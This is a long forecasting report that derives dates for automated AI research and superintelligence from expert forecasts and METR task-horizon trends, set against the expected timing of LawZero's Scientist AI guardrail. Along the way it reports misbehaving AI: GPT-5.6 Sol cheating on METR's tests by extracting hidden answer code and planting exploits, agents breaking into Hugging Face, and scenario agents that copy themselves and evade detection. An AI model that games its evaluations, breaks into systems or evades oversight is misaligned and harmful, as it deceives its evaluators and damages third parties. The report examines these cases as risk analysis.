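| When forecast | Kokotajlo, coding milestone | Lifland, coding milestone | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI |
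|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (superhuman coder) | 2030 (superhuman coder) | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early or mid-2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | November 2028 | Slightly earlier |

Here "AGI" means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The August figure for Kokotajlo comes from another reader's comment on the AI Futures Project post. His AGI median moved later by about two and a half years in the nine months after April 2025, then earlier by about two years over the next seven months. It could move by two years again before LawZero has a working guardrail.

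Lifland and Kokotajlo have worked together on these forecasts since before AI 2027 and still disagree by about two years. Lifland told AI Futures Project readers that their biggest difference outside the model is probably intuition. Kokotajlo looks at recent coding agents and feels that an automated coder will come in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland feels it will take longer. More data on task horizons may not resolve the disagreement.

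### Expert panels and prediction sites

Broader groups of forecasters give much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports an April and May survey of a standing panel of experts, whose median date for AGI was 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, gave 2047.

Both dates assume that AGI comes before 2100 at all. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree by then that AGI exists. Taking that figure as the chance that it arrives, the chance of AGI by 2050 is

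0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4,

so the median without the condition is later than 2050. This is only approximate, because the two medians may belong to different experts.

The institute and Kokotajlo disagree about how fast AI will improve, and the institute's demanding definition explains little of the gap between their forecasts. It requires an AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Kokotajlo's AGI milestone is about as hard to meet, since it requires an AI to match top experts at virtually everything, yet his median for it is more than 20 years earlier.

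Definitions and question wording can still change forecasts enormously. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics who gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task. The median was 2116 when the question was about automating every occupation, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Most respondents probably hadn't thought very carefully about the dates, since the wording moved the median by 69 years.

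The Forecasting Research Institute itself says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. This is a good reason to expect AGI before 2050, but it doesn't show that Kokotajlo's date is right, because AI has improved fastest on benchmarks and coding, while the institute's definition of AGI includes every office job.

Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make forecasts, falls in between. In late July 2026 its median for the first general AI system was October 2032. By early September it had moved to February 2033, according to a comment on the AI Futures Project post. The question also requires robotic skills, such as assembling a complicated model car from instructions, which an AI wouldn't need to take over all the research at an AI company. The Metaculus median for "weakly general" AI, which has an easier set of tests, was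 August 2028.

### Bengio's own dates

In 2023 Bengio gave a range of 5 to 20 years for superhuman intelligence, which is 2028 to 2043. In October 2025 he told The Wall Street Journal that major risks could be 5 to 10 years away, roughly 2030 to 2035, and that people should prepare in case they came sooner. He hasn't published a model or given a median for the automated coder.

He also recommends AI 2027 on the scenario's own website, where he writes that nobody has a crystal ball but that such stories can help people notice important questions. He endorses the exercise without endorsing or disputing its dates.

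Since then, in the April interview and in his essay on the summer's incidents, he has mostly discussed dangers that don't require superhuman intelligence. He therefore seems to think there are several danger dates, some of which have passed.

| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, uplift method (August 2026) | Automated coder | Progress as fast as technically feasible | October 2027 | 80% range: November 2026 to May 2031 |
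| Lifland (December 2025, since moved to mid-2030) | Automated coder | Unclear about slowdowns | Mid-2032 | 80% range: mid-2027 to 2085 |
| FutureSearch (April 2025) | Superhuman coder | Allows for government intervention | 2033 | 80% range: 2027 to after 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts (June 2026) | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | AGI before 2100 | 2050 | 20% chance of no AGI before 2100 |
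| Metaculus (July 2026) | General AI with robotic skills | None | October 2032 | February 2033 by September |
| Bengio (October 2025) | Major risks from AI | None | None given | Five to ten years |

### From a forecast to a danger date

None of these forecasts is specifically about dangerous agents. An automated coder is defined by its ability to do a job, and a company could in principle run one safely. AGI covers many skills that have little to do with danger, such as accountancy. An agent can also be dangerous well before it reaches either milestone, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

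In AI 2027, Agent-2 can also hack, copy itself and evade detection before the superhuman coder arrives, but only two months before. In reality the interval looks longer, because GPT-6 Astra's Critical designation came roughly a year or more before Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder. Subtracting two months from a coding forecast would therefore give a date for dangerous AI hackers that is much too late.

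One can make the conversion explicit by writing

danger date = forecast date + shift,

and giving a reason for the shift. It can be negative. Its uncertainty also has to go into the final range.

Of the forecast events, the automated coder is the closest to the automation of AI research. It could write all of a company's code, including the backdoors that Bengio fears, so a shift of zero is a sensible starting point. But managers under pressure may stop reading the code a year before AI can do every coding task, which would make the shift minus 12 months. Or they may keep control of the important decisions until AI has research taste as good as theirs, a year after it can do every coding task, which would make the shift plus 12 months. A range of 12 months either way covers both cases. The calculation also assumes that the AI would deceive its developers, and coding forecasts do not cover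 that.

For superintelligence, the shift is the time it takes to get there from the automated coder. Kokotajlo's estimates put this at about a year. Lifland told the AI Futures Project's readers that it would be 1.75 years if his own estimate replaced just one of Kokotajlo's inputs, the rate at which AI improves at research taste. In December, Lifland gave a 30% chance that it takes less than a year and a 60% chance that it takes less than three. Linear interpolation between those points puts his median at about 2.3 years.

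Kokotajlo's overall median for the automated coder was mid-2028 in April and a little earlier in August, and his uplift method gives October 2027. Early 2028 is therefore a reasonable working date for his forecast. Lifland's dates also moved only slightly, so mid-2030 is a reasonable working date for his.

| Danger | Starting forecast | Shift and what it assumes | Danger date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation of AI research | Kokotajlo, early 2028 | None: companies hand over AI design when the automated coder arrives | Early 2028 |
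| Automation of AI research | Lifland, mid-2030 | None, on the same assumption | Mid-2030 |
| Superintelligence | Kokotajlo, early 2028 | One year of further AI research | Early 2029 |
| Superintelligence | Lifland, mid-2030 | About 2.3 years of further AI research | Late 2032 |

Adding medians like this is an approximation, and as with LawZero's steps, the true median is probably somewhat later than the sum. Forecasts for successive milestones can also be in the wrong order. A reader of the AI Futures Project post noticed that Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman AI researcher was December 2028, a month after his median for an AI that matches top experts at virtually everything, which would include AI research.

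The expert panel's 2050 date is for AGI, an AI that beats most professionals in every office job. Such an AI could also do an AI company's coding, but AI could automate that coding many years before the last of the other jobs. For the automation of research, 2050 is therefore closer to a latest date than a median. Somebody who trusts the panel would need to estimate how much sooner AI will automate coding, because the panel's answer about AGI doesn't cover that.

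Forecasts that assume no slowdown also need converting to allow for one. Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. The forecasters admit that they hadn't been clear about this before, and that some of them had been assuming it while their published notes implied the opposite. If there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay the automated coder by several years, the chance that it arrives by early 2028 falls from 50% to 35% (0.7 × 50%). The median moves to the date at which the original forecast reaches about 71%, since 0.7 × 71% is roughly 50%. On the range for Kokotajlo's uplift method, that would be some time in 2029.

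## Taking a danger date from task-horizon extrapolation

A danger date can also come from measurements of what AI has already done. The usual measurement is the task horizon, the length of task that the best AI can complete. The AI Futures Project uses it in one of its three methods. Forecasters assume that the current horizon will keep doubling at a steady rate and calculate when it will reach a length that seems dangerous. The calculation is simple, but its inputs are quite uncertain.

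### How METR measures a task horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes one of the long tasks from the original suite in *The latest AI scaling graph*. The task is to write code that matches incoming payments across time zones and currencies without processing any of them twice. Human experts needed 23 hours 37 minutes on average.

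METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions as the AI, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of two hours and eight hours give a length of four hours. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher usually estimates its length.

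Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. It fits a curve for the model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% horizon, since setting t = h gives p = ½. The slope β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply that h is roughly 12 hours and β is roughly 0.6. With those values, the model should succeed on 40% of attempts at 24-hour tasks and 80% of attempts at tasks that take a little over an hour.

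A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the AI usually finishes much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the AI's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

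### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
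| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The first five rows come from the table METR (2026) published in January, before it corrected a mistake in its statistical model. A penalty on steep curves had made every fitted curve a little too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task, so their horizons came out too long. METR removed the penalty on March 3, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes this correction. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut delays a forecast by only about five weeks.

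METR's January post also gives three doubling times for the horizon: 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. At these rates, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 3.6, 7 or 17 in a year.

The rates for shorter periods are less certain because they are based on fewer models. They also depend on the choice of tasks. For the period since 2024, METR's previous suite of 170 tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days and the new suite gave 89, mostly because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

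Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve and found another reason for caution. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any more difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons since 2024 came from progress through this easier range.

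But growth stayed fast afterwards. The horizon rose from one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours with Opus 4.6 less than a year later, doubling about every 97 days. At the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, five hours, the doubling time is 149 days. Four months lies between these figures and seems the best single choice. News reports now also give that figure for METR's original plot.

### Measurements since the summer

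METR has since turned to harder tests. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a budget-limited contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

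A horizon measured on the new tasks wouldn't be strictly comparable with the old series. Even January's smaller change of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. This calculation therefore starts from Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon.

An estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, gives a rough check on whether that starting point is out of date. Todd, whom Naam cites in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, inferred from Anthropic's index of general capability that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. A horizon of 16 hours in April would have grown by mid-November to about 36 hours if it doubled every 196 days, 59 hours if it doubled every four months, and 94 hours if it doubled every 89 days. If Todd's figure is a 50% horizon, growth since April has been closest to the 196-day rate. Starting from 35 hours in November and doubling every four months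 would make the dates below about three months later.

### The calculation

If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after T months it is H₀ × 2^(T/d). Setting this equal to a threshold length H and solving for T gives

time to threshold = d × log₂(H / H₀).

A one-month task takes 167 working hours, which is about 3.4 doublings from 16 hours (log₂(167/16)). A one-year task takes 2,000 hours, which is 7.0 doublings from 16 hours.

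Half the attempts at such a task would still fail, which may be too many for a company that wants to hand work over. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. Starting from there adds about 2.4 doublings (log₂(16/3.1)), or 9.5 months at the four-month rate. Naam puts the 80% horizon at 4 hours, which would add eight months.

These dates count from April 1, 2026.

| Task length and success rate | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Every four months | Every 196 days |
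|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month, 50% | 3.4 | January 2027 | May 2027 | January 2028 |
| One year, 50% | 7.0 | December 2027 | July 2028 | January 2030 |
| One month, 80% | 5.8 | August 2027 | March 2028 | May 2029 |
| One year, 80% | 9.3 | July 2028 | May 2029 | April 2031 |

In its original paper, METR extrapolated the trend since 2019 and got 2030 for one-month tasks at a 50% success rate. The last column of the table gives January 2028 at the same growth rate because AI has progressed faster than that since early 2025. By April 2026, the task length AI could handle had doubled about two more times than the old rate would have predicted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The column assumes that AI keeps this lead but growth returns to the old rate.

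An error in the doubling time shifts the forecast dates more for longer tasks. One extra month per doubling delays the one-month-task date by 3.4 months and the one-year-task date by seven. If METR has overestimated today's horizon by a factor of two, both dates come one doubling later, which is four months at the middle rate.

### Whether the doubling time will stay the same

*METR Time Horizons*, a forecasting essay, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. Companies have been rapidly increasing the share of their computing power that they spend on reinforcement learning, and the essay predicts that this will accelerate growth less once the share is sizable.

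Growth could also speed up as AI helps with AI research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's 11-week investigation of the company, published on November 5. METR found that Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. Naam objects that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the increase. METR, which had access to internal data, was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

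Dividing the four-month doubling time by 1.9 would be wrong, because the four-month figure already includes some of the faster period. A milder adjustment is to start with a four-month doubling and assume that each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, which moves the date for the one-year task at 50% from July 2028 to December 2027. If each takes 10% more time, the date moves to May 2029. In a January post about the limits of the measure, METR (2026) points out that the corresponding input in the AI Futures Model can move the arrival of the automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data to set it.

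### Which success rate matters

The right success rate depends on the danger. A hacking agent can try many targets, so a 20% chance on each may be enough. The fitted curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so using 20% instead of 50% makes the dates 9.5 months earlier if task horizons double every four months. But more attempts won't help with any kinds of task the AI always fails.

An AI that writes the code for its successor without supervision would need to be far more reliable. METR's researchers say some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating. Extending Mythos Preview's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about four minutes. That is nearly eight doublings short of 16 hours, so requiring 99% reliability would add about two and a half years to the 50% dates in the four-month column. This is only an illustration. According to METR's January post, measuring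 a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

### Too few long tasks

METR can't measure today's best models well with its old suite because the suite has so few tasks that these models fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five tasks in the suite take 16 hours or more. None takes more than 30 hours. A one-month threshold is therefore more than five times as long as the longest task METR used to fit the curve, and a one-year threshold is more than 65 times as long.

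With so little data on long tasks, a model's estimated horizon can fall when its performance improves. In March, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The model's actual failures on a few very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which made it cross 50% at a longer task length.

METR also tried leaving out the tasks it had made public, which reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because of a handful of RE-Bench tasks on which the model had done especially well. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. A few tasks can therefore move a forecast by three months even if the model hasn't trained on them or memorised them.

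The human times are noisy too. METR calculates that 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of a task's true length. The longest tasks are probably shorter than METR thinks, because overestimating a task's length can put it among the longest. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Even a 60% reduction would delay the dates by only about five months if horizons double every four months.

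This uncertainty makes the latest points on the graph hard to interpret. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from five to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

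The figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound, so the extrapolated dates could also be too late. If the true horizon was 32 hours, every date in the four-month column should be four months earlier.

### The model that cheated

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the final tests would check.

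| How METR treats the cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | One-month task at four months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | October 2027 |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | November 2026 |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range | Already reached |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for testing whether a model can do the work but less sense for testing whether it is dangerous. Looking for hidden answers in a test environment is close to what OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face, so the 11.3-hour figure may well understate the danger. The 270-hour figure doesn't measure it properly either, because a task that takes a person weeks may have a flaw that an AI can exploit in minutes.

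### Clean tasks and messy work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with clear instructions and nearly everything needed to complete them, and a program can check the result. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who need longer than someone who already knows the project. It has also found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

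Horizons also vary a lot between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar trends but different levels. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, while those for tasks that require looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

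Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers, because the tasks are contrived and the human testers are a small, biased sample. The problem with the testers matters less for the growth rate of the horizons than for their level. If the testers took twice as long as they should have on every task, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but the doubling time wouldn't change. It would change if the testers were slow mainly on the long tasks. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has similarly pointed out that a consistent error in the estimated lengths of long tasks could distort the acceleration seen in 2025.

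Marcus goes further and rejects human time as a measure of difficulty for AI. METR agrees that the measure is very imperfect. OpenAI found that the price of each job in a set of paid freelance software jobs, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, didn't predict whether AI could do it. METR's author doesn't know why. But on METR's own tasks, human time predicts success fairly well, except in the flat stretch that Fithian found. Marcus's objection is therefore a good reason to distrust extrapolation to very different work, but a weaker reason to distrust extrapolation for coding.

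Naam has the most direct evidence about real work. OpenAI and Google have published AI success rates on their staff's tasks, grouped by task length. From these rates, he calculates an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for unclear instructions, impossible tasks and faulty tools. He finds that estimates based on METR's data are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI.

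If the length of tasks AI can complete at 80% success starts at 16 minutes in October 2026 and doubles every four months, it would reach one month in November 2029 and one year in January 2031. Both dates are about 20 months later than in the main table. Naam thinks even this is too fast, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

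Part of the difference may come from whose time is measured. An expert who knows the code can be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, so a task that counts as 16 minutes at OpenAI might count as more than two and a half hours at METR. Messiness would then have to explain only the remaining factor of about three. The threshold has to use the same units as the starting horizon, and a month of an OpenAI researcher's time is a much harder target than a month of a contractor's. Staff may also give AI harder work as it improves, which would hide some of its progress. Still, Naam's data come from the work that matters most for automating AI research, so they are a strong reason to expect that automation later than METR's horizons alone suggest.

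### Choosing a dangerous length

Task length alone does not determine whether an AI agent is dangerous. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, when the longest horizon on METR's chart was still "at least 16 hours", so a one-month threshold is too high for severe cyber capability.

METR doesn't treat any horizon as a threshold for danger either. It estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and considered it alongside specific threats, such as a model that copies itself and escapes control. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon estimate was nearly useless, so METR relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research.

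Very long horizons are also hard to define. In its January post, METR calls speculation about months- or years-long horizons "fraught". Most projects of that length involve working with other people, and METR's suite at that time had no such tasks. It is unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a person's job alone for three years or would need the feedback a manager normally gives.

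AI could complete month-long coding tasks while people still have to decide what to work on. The November update reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can use reinforcement learning to improve coding because a computer can check the result, but the value of a new research direction may take months to become clear.

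Two defensible thresholds for the automation of AI research are completing one-month tasks with 80% success and one-year tasks with 50% success. If task horizons double every four months, AI would reach the first in March 2028 and the second in July 2028, so mid-2028 is a reasonable working date. The dates in the main table range from January 2027 to April 2031, and Naam's data support the later half of that range. Kokotajlo's forecasts gave a similar date of early 2028, but this is weak confirmation because he also uses METR's horizons.

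The method can't give a date for superintelligence. METR defines a task's length by how long a person needs to complete it, so the scale doesn't extend to work that no person could do.

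## Calculating the gap

The task-horizon method puts the automation of AI research in mid-2028, and the combined estimate for the frontier-scale predictor (version C) is January 2031. The gap is two and a half years, so on these figures the critics are right. Other forecasts, some of the most important of which changed in November 2026, give very different gaps.

### The newest danger dates

This report has so far used early 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Eli Lifland. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives exact August medians for the automated coder that are a few months earlier, November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland.

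In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best ones without AI. A company could hand over AI design at that point, so this milestone is a better marker of the danger than the automated coder. In August, Kokotajlo had given the superhuman researcher only even odds of arriving before 2029.

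METR's investigation of Anthropic caused most of this change. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's estimates that AI help now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Even in Kokotajlo's August model, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4%. Lifland's group then estimated the date in several ways. The earliest median, February 2027, came from their existing model after they kept only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7 figure. The latest, mid-2028, came from extending the trend in employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work.

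Readers have good reasons not to rely completely on the new forecast. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, so almost no outsiders can check the conclusion. The forecasters published in a hurry and warn that their modelling may contain errors. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, so his median seems to fall in that year.

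Kokotajlo's new forecast puts the median no later than the end of 2027. Lifland now shares that forecast, so his August date of January 2030 is relevant to readers who think he overreacted to the METR report.

### Gaps in years

In this table, a plus sign means Scientist AI comes after the danger. The table compares versions A and C with the automation of AI research, and version D, the agent, with superintelligence. Kokotajlo puts superintelligence a year after automation, and Lifland puts it about 2.3 years after.

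| Version and middle date | Kokotajlo, end of 2027 | Four-month horizon doubling, July 2028 | Lifland's August date, January 2030 | Expert panel, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the fine-tuned guardrail (July 2028) | +0.5: too close to call | 0: too close to call | −1.5: in time | −21.5: in time |
| C, the frontier-scale predictor (January 2031) | +3.0: late | +2.5: late | +1.0: too close to call | −19: in time |
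| D, the agent, against superintelligence (January 2032) | +3.0: late | No date | −0.3: too close to call | −18 or lower: in time |

A gap of a year or less is inconclusive, because managers might hand over AI design a year before or after the milestone in the forecast. The horizon method can't give a date for superintelligence. The panel forecast the arrival of AGI, which should come no later than superintelligence, so −18 is the least favourable figure for D in that column.

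C is still the proper comparison for the automation of AI research, so the row for version A shows only whether companies will have some kind of guardrail when they hand over AI design. Version A is already late for severe cyber capability, which OpenAI's agents reached by September 2026. If version A arrives in July 2028, companies will have gone 22 months without it.

Bengio has given some reason to hope that A will come sooner. In the April interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin asked what LawZero could do within three to 12 months if it received a lot of money and talented people. Bengio named the data-rewriting software and a guardrail made by fine-tuning, which he said "could happen quickly" if the engineering went well. The government money came in September 2026. A guardrail finished a year later would be ready about three months before the end of 2027, which is hardly enough time for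 a company to test and install it.

The expert panel's column deserves the least weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared earlier forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were only a little too optimistic, since what they expected within six months generally took six to 18. Todd's results suggest that the panel's date of 2050 is too late, though they don't show by how much. If it is ten years too late, C still has nine years to spare.

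The two earliest dates could also be wrong. If the forecast starts from Naam's figures for OpenAI's own staff, AI would complete year-long tasks with 80% success in January 2031. C is due the same month, so the gap would be zero.

### Why subtracting medians isn't enough

C and D are both three years late in Kokotajlo's column, but D has a better chance of arriving in time. C is expected in about four years and needed within about one, while D is expected in about five and needed within about two. D would therefore have to be finished in less than half its expected time, and C in about a quarter. Projects miss their dates in proportion to the time they need, so the ratio of the two times matters more than the difference.

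A gap between medians also leaves out how uncertain each date is. If both dates were certain to within a month, a one-year gap would show which comes first. The ranges here are so wide that C has a fair chance of coming first even when its median is a year later.

One can calculate that chance by assuming that both times are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow the normal bell curve. This suits the time a project takes because it can't be negative and can overrun by much more than it can finish early. If the two times are also independent, then

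P(Scientist AI first) = Φ( ln(m_S⁻¹ × m_D) / √(s_S² + s_D²) ),

where m_S⁻¹ × m_D is simply m_D ÷ m_S. Here m_S is the median number of years until the chosen version of Scientist AI is ready, and m_D is the median number of years until the danger. The log-spreads s_S and s_D are the standard deviations of the natural logarithms of those two times. Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below z, so Φ(0) is 50%.

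Scientist AI comes first if the logarithm of its time minus the logarithm of the danger's time is below zero. If the two logarithms are independent and normal, their difference is also normal, with mean ln m_S − ln m_D and variance equal to the sum of their variances. The formula then uses Φ to calculate the chance that this difference is below zero.

### The chance that Scientist AI comes first

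Counting from December 2026, C's median of January 2031 is 49 months away, or about four years. Take 0.6 for both spreads, which gives each time an 80% chance of falling within a factor of about 2.2 of its median. For C, that means between 1.9 and 8.6 years. Against the horizon date, 1.6 years away, the calculation is

ln(1.6 / 4) / √(0.36 + 0.36) = −0.92 / 0.85 = −1.08,

and Φ(−1.08) is about 14%.

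The same calculation gives the following chances for the other pairs. The medians and spreads are both assumptions, so the second digit of each chance means very little.

| Version and median time | End of 2027 (1.1 years) | July 2028 (1.6 years) | January 2030 (3.1 years) | 2050 (23 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1.6 years | 33% | 50% | 78% | Over 99% |
| C, 4 years | 6% | 14% | 38% | 98% |
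| D, 5.1 years, against superintelligence | 15% | No date | 53% | At least 96% |

Lifland's April median of mid-2030, 3.6 years away, would give C a 45% chance. When the AI Futures Project revised its forecast between April and November, that chance fell to about 6%, although LawZero's schedule had not changed.

The assumed spread of 0.6 is reasonable for LawZero's side. The ranges already reached for A and C, measured from October 2026, imply spreads of about 0.75 and 0.5. The danger dates look less certain than that. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by January 2027, five months away, and 90% by April 2030, 44 months away. In a lognormal distribution, those two points lie 2.56 spreads apart, so his spread was

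ln(44 / 5) / 2.56 ≈ 0.85.

Using that for s_D raises C's chance against the end of 2027 from 6% to 11%.

Lifland's August forecast fits the formula much less well. His 10% and 90% dates were June 2027 and October 2070. A lognormal curve through those points would have its median in September 2032, but his median was January 2030. He thought an automated coder would probably come fairly soon but might take many decades, and a single lognormal curve can't describe both beliefs. The long tail gives slow projects more time, so C's chance against this forecast is probably closer to even than the table's 38%.

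The formula also assumes that LawZero or somebody else eventually finishes. If C had a 60% chance of ever working, the 38% would fall to 23% and the 14% to about 8%. This correction should be smaller for A, because fine-tuning an existing model requires neither a new theorem nor billions of dollars.

*Safety timelines*, published in 2022 by members of Apart Research, an AI safety group, contains a similar calculation. Fourteen people in London drew their forecasts for AGI on a whiteboard, then tried to do the same for a solution to alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people want. Very few had ever thought about when alignment would be solved. Those who gave a date put it about 15 years away, in 2037.

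The group turned this into a normal distribution centred on 2037 with a standard deviation of ten years. They repeatedly drew one date from it and another from the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI, and the solution came first in 58.73% of the draws. They said they had chosen the distribution only for illustration, so the result is less precise than the two decimal places imply.

A normal distribution is a poor choice here because it extends into the past. The one centred on 2037 gives about a 7% chance that somebody had solved alignment before the meeting took place. This problem matters more as the danger gets closer. By July 2026 the Metaculus median had moved to August 2028. If we treat that as a fixed date and keep the 2037 distribution, the chance of solving alignment by then falls to about 20%, but about 16 of those 20 points represent alignment already solved by December 2026.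 Excluding that impossible part reduces the chance to about 5%. A lognormal distribution for the time to a solution avoids the problem because it starts at zero.

*Safety timelines* also goes a step further, to the risk that remains:

remaining risk = original risk × (1 − P(solved in time) × P(solution works)).

The paper assumes that a solution would have a 90% chance of leading to a good future. If it also had a 38% chance of being in time, it would reduce the risk by about a third (0.38 × 0.9). Ninety per cent is far too high for version A, but the formula is still useful because it separates the chance of being in time from the chance of working. A guardrail with a 78% chance of being in time and a 20% chance of preventing a disaster would reduce the risk by about 16% (0.78 × 0.2), less than half as much.

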